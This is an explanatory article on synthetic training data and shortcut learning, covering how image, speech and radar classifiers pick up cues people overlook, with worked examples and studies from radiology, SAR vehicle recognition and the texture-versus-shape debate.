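# Synthetic training data and the cues AI models learn from it

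## Synthetic data and what realism means for a model

Synthetic data comes from a generator, which can be a simulator, another computer program or a generative model. Driving simulators and chatbots are examples. Real data comes from instruments that record the world or from people's writing. The Royal Society (2022) gives medical tests and banking transactions as sources of real data, and a mathematical model or algorithm as the source of synthetic data. Developers use both kinds to train machine learning models. Training adjusts a model using many examples so that it can turn an input, such as a photograph, a sound clip or a patient's record, into an output.

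The term "synthetic data" has no settled definition, as a group of researchers complains in *Synthetic data*, a notice from the International Journal of Population Data Science. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) adopts the wording of a report for the Royal Society, which specifies that the generator is built to solve a data science task. The paper also describes synthetic data as an attempt to mimic the statistical properties of real data. That attempt can fail, and looking at the data is a poor way to tell, so developers have to measure whether a model learns the same things from the synthetic data as from the original.

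### Three ways of making it

The oldest method is simulation. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves, with the record of each run becoming training data. For images, artists build 3D models of cars, houses and people, and software places them in a scene, computes the light and renders a picture. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a commercial game engine, works this way. Liu and David note that programmers tend to simplify or leave out details such as friction, air resistance, changes of light and sensor delays. The output is usually cleaner than real data.

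A generative model is a neural network trained on a collection of real examples, rather than programmed with written rules, to produce new examples in the same style. Image generators produce pictures this way, and language models produce text. What the network can produce depends on what was in the collection. The UK Statistics Authority warns in *Synthetic Data and Ethics* that the output may lack the original data's outliers, and that its quality is limited by the quality of the input data and the generator.

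Developers can also start from a real example and change it. They blur a photograph, shift patients' ages by a few years, add traffic noise to a voice recording, or have a language model rephrase a web page. Much of the result is still real, so the synthetic part is easy to overlook.

Cofone and colleagues classify synthetic data differently, by how much it depends on assumptions about the world and how sound those assumptions are. Simulated games of Go can be perfectly reliable without any recorded games, because the rules are known. They contrast this with a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on past applicants' CVs, mostly from men, and that learned to mark women down. Correcting it with invented CVs of successful women would require first guessing what such CVs look like. Synthetic data therefore causes problems when the generator's assumptions are wrong or too narrow, not simply because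 it is artificial.

### Adding to real data, or doing without it

Synthetic data can supplement a real training set or replace it. In a supplemented set, the real examples can correct some of the generator's errors. Replacement is more demanding because the model never sees anything the generator leaves out. It depends heavily on coverage, the share of real cases that have synthetic examples close to them. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) distinguishes between using synthetic data as a stand-in for a confidential dataset, as extra examples to improve a model, and as extra records to steady a statistical estimate. Data that works for one of these purposes may not work for another.

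People do either for much the same reasons. Collecting real data takes money and time, it is sometimes dangerous, and some cases are too rare to collect in quantity. Liu and David cite researchers who used CARLA to make pictures of fire hydrants and crosswalks, which are too rare in street datasets, and *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise rare brain tumours from generated MRI scans. However, a simulator produces only the rare events that someone thought to include, and Liu and David also observe that simulated data often lacks such events.

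Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset lets developers train face models without photographs of real people. The protection is weaker when the generator learned from personal records. Cofone and colleagues warn that it can reproduce an unusual combination of attributes so closely that someone could identify the person behind it.

Rendering also makes it easier to produce labels, the correct answers attached to each example. A person who labels street photographs has to trace every pedestrian by hand, whereas a renderer can output their exact positions from the data it used to draw the scene. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023), a dataset of rendered city streets from Intel Labs, includes a label for a pedestrian no human annotator would find, 70 metres from the camera and 98 per cent hidden, with 6 of 315 pixels visible.

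### Test sets, cues and shortcuts

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft guide for engineers, Andrew Ng (2018) imagines a team building an app to find cats in users' pictures. The team downloads pictures from websites and puts 70 per cent into a training set, the examples from which the model learns. It keeps the other 30 per cent out of training as a held-out test set, which it uses to measure the model's performance. The model does well on both sets but fails in the app, because users send phone pictures that are blurrier and darker than the website pictures.

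A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can hide how badly a model will do in use. Ng gives the example of a model with 1 per cent error on its training set, 1.5 per cent on new examples from the same source, and 10 per cent on examples from the setting where people will use it. The small rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent shows that the model copes with new pictures, so the much larger rise to 10 per cent comes from the change of source. For synthetic data, the corresponding check is to train only on synthetic examples and test on held-out real ones, as *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) does for image classifiers. Testing on synthetic images instead can greatly overstate a model's accuracy on real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports classifiers with over 90 per cent accuracy on generated images and under 20 per cent on real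 ones.

A cue is any property of an input that a model uses to reach its output. A model that recognizes cats in pictures can use the shape of the ears as a cue, and it might also use the resolution of the file. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not predict it reliably where people will use the model. For example, if all the cat pictures in the training data came from one website that prints its logo in the corner, the logo would predict the label very well in training but would not help the model recognize cats in photos taken with a phone.

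An example's provenance, meaning whether it is real or synthetic and which generator made it, can also become a shortcut. A hospital with few tumour scans might use generated scans for the tumour half of its training set and real scans for the healthy half. A model could then classify every training example correctly by detecting which scans were generated, without learning anything about tumours.

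AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a person or a classifier separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image gets a higher score for "synthetic" than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists who tried to tell generated images of lesions from real ones had an AUROC of 0.507. Their accuracy of 0.67 does not by itself show that they did better than guessing, because accuracy depends on the mix of images. Answering "real" every time would give the same accuracy on a set that was two-thirds real. The specialists' AUROC is good evidence that the images look right to doctors, but a classifier trained on the same images might score very differently.

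### Ng's car noise and car designs

Chapter 43 of Ng's book is about the gap between what people notice and what a model can use. In its example, a speech recogniser works well on recordings from quiet rooms and poorly in cars. The team downloads clips of engine and road noise and adds them to the quiet speech instead of recording people in cars. Each resulting clip sounds like someone talking in a moving car.

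Now suppose the team has 1,000 hours of speech but only 1 hour of noise. Each second of noise then recurs about 1,000 times, under different sentences. The model can lower its error on these clips by learning the hums and rattles of that particular hour and discounting them. Training doesn't penalise this, because the training set contains no other noise. The model overfits, meaning it adjusts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones, in this case speech recorded in a car that sounds different.

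More noise does not necessarily help. Ng also considers a case with 1,000 hours of unrepeated noise from only 10 cars. A model can still overfit to those 10 cars, and a search for duplicate audio would not reveal the problem.

Listeners don't notice that the clips share so few sources of noise, partly because, in Ng's words, "all car noise sounds the same to most of us" and people focus on the speech. Listeners also play one clip at a time, and each clip is a fair imitation of speech in a car. Nobody can hear the lack of variety in a single clip, but a model goes through the whole collection, usually many times.

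His example with pictures has the same structure. A team wants to recognise cars and borrows the 3D models from a video game, which contains about 20 car designs. It uses them to render 100,000 training images, about 5,000 per design, with varied paint and viewpoints. A player hardly notices the same cars repeating in new colours, but a model trained on these images can learn those 20 shapes thoroughly and still fail to recognise the other designs on real roads. A good 3D model of a car is expensive to build, while another picture of it costs almost nothing, so teams have an incentive to render many images of a few designs.

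Ng concludes that it is sometimes easier to make data that "appears realistic to a person" than data that "appears realistic to a computer". He advises making the examples representative and avoiding properties that let an algorithm "distinguish synthesized from non-synthesized examples". He admits that this is hard to do, and that his teams have sometimes needed weeks to get the details close enough for the data to have a significant effect.

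All of this is supposition, since Ng reports no measurements in the chapter and writes that the game cars will "probably" not work well. Later experiments mostly support his point about variety. Grau and Hagn trained models on successive portions of two rendered street datasets and tested them on real photographs of European streets. The models recognised people better as the number of distinct 3D people rose, but more images of the same 3D objects did not reliably help. Each portion came from a later stage of development, so other improvements may account for some of the gain.

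In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), Choi, Wang and colleagues varied only the number of generated scenes (backgrounds and objects) in which a robot's control model practised picking things up. Practising in 50 scenes rather than one raised the success rate by 24.7 percentage points on simulated scenes the model had not seen before. Tests with real objects show a similar pattern. In *SimFoundry* (2026), adding nine variants of an object to its single digital copy in simulation raised real-world task success by 17 per cent on average. In *Procedural Generation of Articulated Simulation-Ready Assets* (2025), a robot trained on more than 300 simulated doors opened a real one in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with none in 10 after training on 6 doors. However, this test used only one real door and twenty attempts in total, and the two sets of training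 doors came from different sources.

Results with rendered cars, however, have been better than he predicted. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) tested models that estimate which way a car is facing. The model trained on rendered cars did much better than a model trained on one real dataset and about as well as a model trained on another. Mixing rendered and real images gave the best results. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) gave up on realism. Its images, made from just 36 car models, were "crude (and almost cartoonish)", with random lights, random backgrounds and stray floating cones and spheres. This technique, called domain randomisation, varies irrelevant properties so widely that they cannot predict the label. The researchers considered the crudeness an asset, even though anyone could tell the images from photographs.

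So training data can differ recognizably from the data a model will be used on and still be useful, although Ng's advice ties usefulness to realism. *Machine Learning Yearning* gives an example a few chapters earlier. Website pictures of cats look different from phone pictures, yet Ng recommends adding them to the training set if the network is large enough, because a cat picture gets the same label whichever source it comes from. House prices from Detroit would hurt a model for New York, because a house of the same size sells for a different price there. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for generated images. A classifier could largely separate them from real ones, yet among models trained in the ordinary way on synthetic images, those with lower error on synthetic data also tended to have lower error on real data.

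Anyone who wants to train on synthetic data therefore needs to answer two questions, instead of asking whether the data looks real. The first is whether the model can distinguish the synthetic examples from the real ones, which a developer can check by training a classifier to separate them (the two-sample classifier test). If it can, the second is whether the difference changes what the model learns.

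## How training selects cues that people would not use

A neural network starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights. The training program feeds it labelled examples, and for each one the network outputs a probability for every possible label. A formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a penalty, which is large when the correct label got a low probability. The program then works out whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the penalty, moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

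The training program has only pixels, labels and a penalty, and any change of weights that makes the correct labels more probable counts as an improvement. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a cue as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is, scaled so that its average is zero. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a cue is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, and training can use any such cue to lower the loss. A person sorting cat pictures already knows that cats have ears and tails, but training does not favor these over an equally predictive pattern in the pixel noise.

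### A worked example with two cues

In the hospital example, the tumour scans are generated, the healthy scans are real, and half the scans show a tumour. Cue A, a visible outline, matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Cue B, a faint regularity from the generator, matches it 99 per cent of the time. The cues are independent given the label, so one is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is wrong. In 1,000 training scans, both cues match the label in 891, only B matches in 99, only A matches in 9, and neither matches in 1.

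The best weight for each cue is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for A and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 for B. The model adds a cue's weight if the cue points to a tumour, subtracts it if the cue points to a healthy patient, and answers "tumour" if the total is positive. Because 4.60 is larger than 2.20, the model follows B whenever the cues disagree, and its training accuracy is 99 per cent. This is the right policy on the training data, since B is correct in 99 of the 108 scans where the cues disagree. Cue A affects only the model's confidence, which is 99.9 per cent when the cues agree and 92 per cent when they don't.

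When the hospital uses the model on real patients, B becomes random. The model still follows B, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, yet it remains at least 92 per cent confident in every answer. A model using A alone would still be 90 per cent accurate. As with Ng's cat app, a held-out test set from the original collection would not have revealed the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a real case of this kind of shortcut, an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

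The hospital could weaken B by adding scans in which B is random. B would then match the label in 99 per cent of the old scans and 50 per cent of the new ones, and its overall accuracy would drop below A's once the new scans made up more than about 18 per cent of the set. This assumes that the model can't tell the old scans from the new ones. If it can, it may learn to follow B on the old scans and A on the new ones, which makes its behaviour on scans from elsewhere hard to predict.

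### Simplicity bias

The arithmetic above also assumes that training finds the best weight for both cues. But real networks learn some cues much more easily than others, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified the images perfectly. When the researchers swapped the digits at random between images, the networks did no better than chance, but swapping the photographs had no effect. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when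 trained on the photographs alone.

The digit was also a slightly better cue in that test, so the researchers ran another in which the easy cue was worse than the alternatives. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number gave the label in nine-tenths of the examples and carried no information in the rest, so a model using only that number would be 95 per cent accurate. Each of the other 49 numbers determined the label exactly, but the two classes alternated along the number line in seven bands, so a model would need six cut-off points instead of one. Six networks of different sizes all reached 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on new examples, but this fell to 50 per cent when the researchers scrambled the easy number. The same networks reached 100 per cent when trained without the easy number.

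This happens partly because the size of each weight change depends on how much error remains. An easy cue removes most of the error early in training, so little remains for the network to learn a harder one from. In Shah and colleagues' test with lists of numbers, the networks got at least 98 per cent of the training examples right, which suggests that they memorised most of the uninformative ones. After that, there was almost no penalty for ignoring the better cues.

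"Simple" here describes how a network separates the classes, and has little to do with what people find simple, such as telling a car from a truck. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. A standard network relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour was the better predictor. In simpler tests with lists of numbers, deeper networks showed more of this bias, while models without nonlinear steps showed little. A trace that a generator leaves across a whole image would presumably be highly available, because it covers so many pixels.

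Networks behave similarly outside these artificial puzzles. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) covers tasks in which fine surface patterns distinguish the classes. The networks often relied on a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes across the image), even though the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the class better.

The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as an ideal compressor that looks for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of the description, in bits, is

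*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the cost of describing the model itself, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average cost per example of the model's imperfect predictions. With few examples *L* dominates and the simple cue wins. With many examples *D* dominates and the more predictive cue wins, however complicated it is.

For the two cues above, a model that uses only A needs about 0.47 bits to encode each label, against 0.08 for one that uses only B. Suppose B is an intricate pattern that takes 10,000 more bits to describe than A. The ideal learner would then use A until it had about 26,000 examples, and B after that. More data would make this model less reliable in the hospital. In the opposite case, where the shortcut is simple and the sound cue is complicated, more data helps. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of digits in which colour and a small watermark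 competed with the digit's shape, and report that networks changed cues in the order the theory predicts.

If this is right, producing synthetic examples in bulk carries a risk beyond Ng's worry about repeated car noise. A very large set from one generator gives a network enough data to learn even complicated regularities of that generator. But the theory treats networks as ideal compressors, which they only approximate.

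People have a simplicity bias too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 participants learned to sort drawings of bugs, all but two of which followed a rule about a single feature. Both the participants and the networks given the same task favoured the simple rule. Networks therefore differ from people largely in which cues are easy for them to learn, and developers may be able to change that. Shah and colleagues found that two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed examples, did not cure the bias. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which uses their digit-and-photograph images, reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

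### Training on images that look mislabelled

The researchers in these experiments planted the cues themselves, but Ilyas and colleagues looked for cues that already exist in ordinary photographs and that people don't notice. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them.

The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a target class for each training image, such as "frog" for an image of a dog. They adjusted the dog image's pixels by tiny amounts until the classifier's answer was "frog", and saved the image with that label. To a person, it was still a photograph of a dog, with the wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on a set of images altered this way, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

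One version of the experiment used randomly chosen targets, and the new network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on the normal test images. The other version used a fixed rule that gave every dog the target "frog", for example, and the network reached 43.7 per cent. Guessing gives 10 per cent, and training on the original images gives 95.3 per cent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, random targets gave 87.9 per cent and the fixed rule gave 64.4 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for normal training.

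The second version is the stronger test because of its fixed rule. The visible cues in that training set all point to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would call every normal photograph of a dog a frog. The network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also be present in unaltered photographs. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary photographs contain cues that people overlook and that predict the class of new photographs, so these cues are not just noise that a network has memorised. The experiment doesn't show that they account for most of what an ordinary classifier does.

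The random version is weaker evidence because the small changes can also carry faint traces of visible cues, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A simple model restricted to cues that survive small perturbations reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the normal test images after training on the random set. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, so these traces don't explain the 43.7 per cent.

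*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the main reply. Nakkiran altered images so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations almost never fooled a newly trained network, and a network trained on the altered images with their wrong labels got only 2.5 per cent of normal test images right, against 23.7 per cent with the standard kind of alteration. So some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network and carry no information about the photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed, but said they had claimed only that useful cues of this kind exist and cause part of the problem, a claim that Nakkiran's result does not contradict.

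His results weaken the case that networks generally favour the hidden cues, since which kind of cue prevails evidently depends on how the images were altered. With the standard alterations, his network gave 23.7 per cent of normal test images the correct label, which matched the hidden cues, and 40.4 per cent the label that the visible cues had pointed to in training. With a different limit on the size of the changes, the figures were 33.2 per cent for the hidden cues and 27.3 per cent for the visible ones.

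People can apparently pick up some of these cues when the task calls for it, even though they would not use them to name the object, so calling the cues "hidden" is a slight exaggeration. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

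Nakkiran also pointed out that relabelling the classes in the fixed-rule experiment produces a training set in which every image looks normal and has its correct label, but contains tiny changes that point to another class. A network trained on it would give a predictable wrong answer for 43.7 per cent of normal photographs, such as calling cats birds. This follows from the original result without a new experiment, and it matters more for synthetic data than the dispute does. Someone checking such a dataset by eye, image by image, would find nothing wrong with it.

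In a reverse experiment, the team rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the cues used by a network that resists small perturbations. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that had good accuracy and also resisted perturbations. Changing the data alone was enough to change which cues the network learned.

### The dispute over texture and shape

Much of the debate about how networks and people recognize objects differently has been about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with conflicting cues by using a program to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs, the standard type of image network at the time) trained on ImageNet, and recorded which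 of the two objects each named.

People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of cases. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape in 22.1 per cent and the texture in the rest. The three other networks in the main comparison also favoured texture, though one by only 57 per cent to 43. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object, which both people and networks often gave.

ImageNet itself may explain the preference for texture. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still included the right label in its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. If small patches are enough to do that well, training does little to favour overall shape. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted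 the label. The small-patch network scored only 10 per cent on the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 per cent of the conflict images, up from 22 per cent. Repainting uses the same idea as domain randomisation, and none of the repainted images would pass for a photograph.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion that CNNs are biased towards texture, which many researchers had accepted for several years. They find fault with the test. The "textures" also carried colour and bits of shape, since some were pictures of many small objects side by side. The program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered far more of the image than the shape did. Hermann and colleagues' circles and squares show how much this difference in area can matter. Human participants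 answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shapes of parts (local shape). They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 images, and each person saw only one version of each image. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

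| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture, and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the earlier test may have made this look like a preference for texture.

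The two designs can give different results for the same model, because a conflict test measures which cue the model follows when the cues disagree, while a suppression test measures how well it performs without one of them. In a conflict test, the two-cue model from the hospital follows B every time, so a researcher would conclude that it relies entirely on B. In a suppression test, the researcher blanks out B so that it adds nothing to the total, and the model uses A and keeps 90 of its 99 percentage points. The researcher would then conclude that B hardly matters. Both tests are relevant to synthetic data, since a generator can leave a cue out or make it point the wrong way.

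The new test also has weaknesses. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape information in an image, while smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture. Networks may have coped better with smoothing partly because it left about half the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The comparison with people is more reliable, because people saw the same altered images. Smoothing reduced their accuracy by 2 per cent and that of the basic ResNet-50 by about 20 per cent. So the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture looks wrong, but a CNN with basic training still depends on texture more than people do.

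The cues a model relies on also depend on the subject matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, it relied heavily on texture. In most of the medical datasets, it relied more on colour than it did in ordinary photographs. A developer therefore can't assume that a generator whose errors are harmless in street scenes will be safe for pathology slides. Later results with image classifiers show that texture errors matter particularly for generated images.

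### Model size and human-like cues

The same experiment gives some evidence that size alone does little to make a model's cues more human-like. The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table have the same number of weights, about 26 million, but the one with the better training recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was suppressed. EfficientNet, which is slightly larger, kept only 24 per cent. ViT, DeiT and CLIP are transformers with about 87 million weights each, yet ViT did hardly better than the much smaller ResNet-50 with modern training. All of these models are small next to current ones, so the comparison can't show what happens in much larger models.

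CLIP came closest to people when the researchers suppressed overall shape, local shape or texture, though EfficientNet was slightly closer when they removed colour. CLIP learned from captioned images instead of a fixed list of labels, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that this pushes a model towards the concepts people use. But captions don't record which images people think look alike, so CLIP is only indirect evidence about models trained to match human judgements. Burgert and colleagues also cite Muttenthaler and colleagues, who argue that how closely a model matches people's concepts depends more on what it is trained to do than on its size. A model can lose as much accuracy as people do when a cue is removed and still use other cues that people don't notice, like those in Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs. The suppression test did not try to isolate such cues.

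## Documented cases in radiology, radar and speech

Models also learn shortcuts from real data, as researchers have found in medicine, radar and speech. This is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to small, unconscious movements of the people questioning it. Many of the checks researchers used to find these shortcuts would also work on synthetic data.

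Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A common check is to train a new model on only the backgrounds of images or the silent parts of recordings. If that model does well, the background or silence predicts the label, but a model trained on whole images or recordings might still not use it. To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, or change how well it predicts the label, and see whether the model's answers change.

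### Cues people see but ignore

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups often took the X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another. This is the same design as in the hospital example, except that a second real source replaces the generator. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design to see what such models learn, using 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital.

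A radiologist would look for cloudy areas in the lungs. The copied model did well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of its performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the patients' shoulders, and the letters marking left and right.

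The researchers then edited some X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. About four raised the negative image's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving one negative patient's collarbones to the top corners of the picture raised the odds about 700-fold. The researchers hand-picked these few images, but they tested the trained model itself, so the results show directly that it relied on these cues.

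DeGrave and colleagues also tested more benign explanations. Simpler networks still did well on their own test images and badly on images from elsewhere. The original networks did the same when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it. A model trained with both groups of patients from one region of Spain also had this problem.

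Later work suggests that careful collection removes at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a set of X-rays that computer scientists assembled, but not in three sets that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason why so few models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic.

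Radar allows a cleaner test, because the images are small and a program can black out the vehicle. Radar researchers have known for two decades that networks identifying a vehicle also use the grass around it, which a human analyst would ignore. Most of the evidence comes from MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles, on which networks reach about 99 per cent accuracy. The images are real data from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can picture the ground in any weather and is called "synthetic" because of its antenna.

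*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the old checks with a modern network, ConvNeXt, and applied them to ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection with 40 civilian vehicles in five settings. For the background-only control, Shaya blacked out a square around the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The vehicle-only control kept the square and blacked out everything else. The square was the same size in every image, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle. Another network was given only the square's position and no radar image. It got 5.2 per cent right on ATRNet-STAR, where guessing would get 2.5 per cent, so the vehicle's position revealed very little about which vehicle it was.

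Shaya ran the same controls on SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network that learns general features from a large collection and is then adapted to particular tasks. SARATR-X was first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and ConvNeXt on photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, Shaya trained the networks on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

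| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| ConvNeXt, background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| ConvNeXt, vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| SARATR-X, whole image | 99.1 | 91.3 | 16.8 |
| SARATR-X, background only | 79.2 | 67.5 | 6.0 |
| SARATR-X, vehicle only | not tested | not tested | 26.1 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

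In the MSTAR test, ConvNeXt correctly identified nearly three quarters of the vehicles from only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The ground therefore contains cues to the vehicle's identity, although a network could do almost as well without them. In the new scenes, blacking out the background raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 8 points, which shows that networks trained on whole images do use these cues.

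However, the background explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. On the scenes it had trained on, ConvNeXt was 96.8 per cent accurate with whole images and 94.7 per cent with the vehicle alone, so accuracy fell by more than 60 points in both cases. Some of the vehicle-only drop may still be due to the background, because the "vehicle-only" square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45, so the square also showed some of the surrounding ground.

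Shaya concludes that SARATR-X, the radar foundation model, relies on the background more than ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X's background-only scores were 4 to 6 points higher in every run, while the whole-image scores were about equal. Shaya's conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence allows, because the background-only networks never saw a vehicle. In the new scenes, removing the background raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a small difference in the same direction. Shaya also tested only one foundation model with one training recipe. The results do show that pretraining on radar images didn't remove the shortcut. Shaya's untested explanation is that SARATR-X learned a lot about terrain by filling in hidden parts of radar images.

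Two older experiments on MSTAR measured how much trained networks relied on the ground around the vehicle. Shaya cites Belloni and colleagues, who removed the ground from the test images and saw accuracy fall from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as far as when they covered the vehicle. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the ground with noise in every combination, and used the changes in output to estimate each region's share of the influence on it. The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks. The exact shares are uncertain because the alterations may themselves cause errors, as with Burgert and colleagues' shuffled images.

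Li and colleagues also found part of the reason the networks relied on the ground. The brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differed between classes in the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, where the height and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echo. An analyst who sees the grass in every picture may well miss the differences in it that a network uses.

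In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on radar images of forty vehicle types. All forty had training images from a shallow viewing angle, but only thirty also had images from a steep one. Shaya repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten without steep images. At the steep angle, the networks recognised the ten types in 9.0 per cent of images, compared with 22.4 per cent when no vehicle had steep training images. They assigned 89.5 per cent of those images to one of the other thirty types. The networks seem to have learned that a steep view meant one of those thirty. If only some classes in a training set have synthetic examples, a network could similarly learn to associate signs of synthetic origin with those classes. Shaya suggests filling gaps in the data with simulated radar images, but warns that these still differ from measured ones.

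### Cues people cannot perceive

Researchers seldom check whether people miss the cues that a model uses. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this. They blacked out the lungs in some chest X-rays and a whole rectangle around the lungs in others, then asked a radiology resident which of five conditions each patient had. The resident found 2 of the 35 cases in these images, including an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are blacked out.

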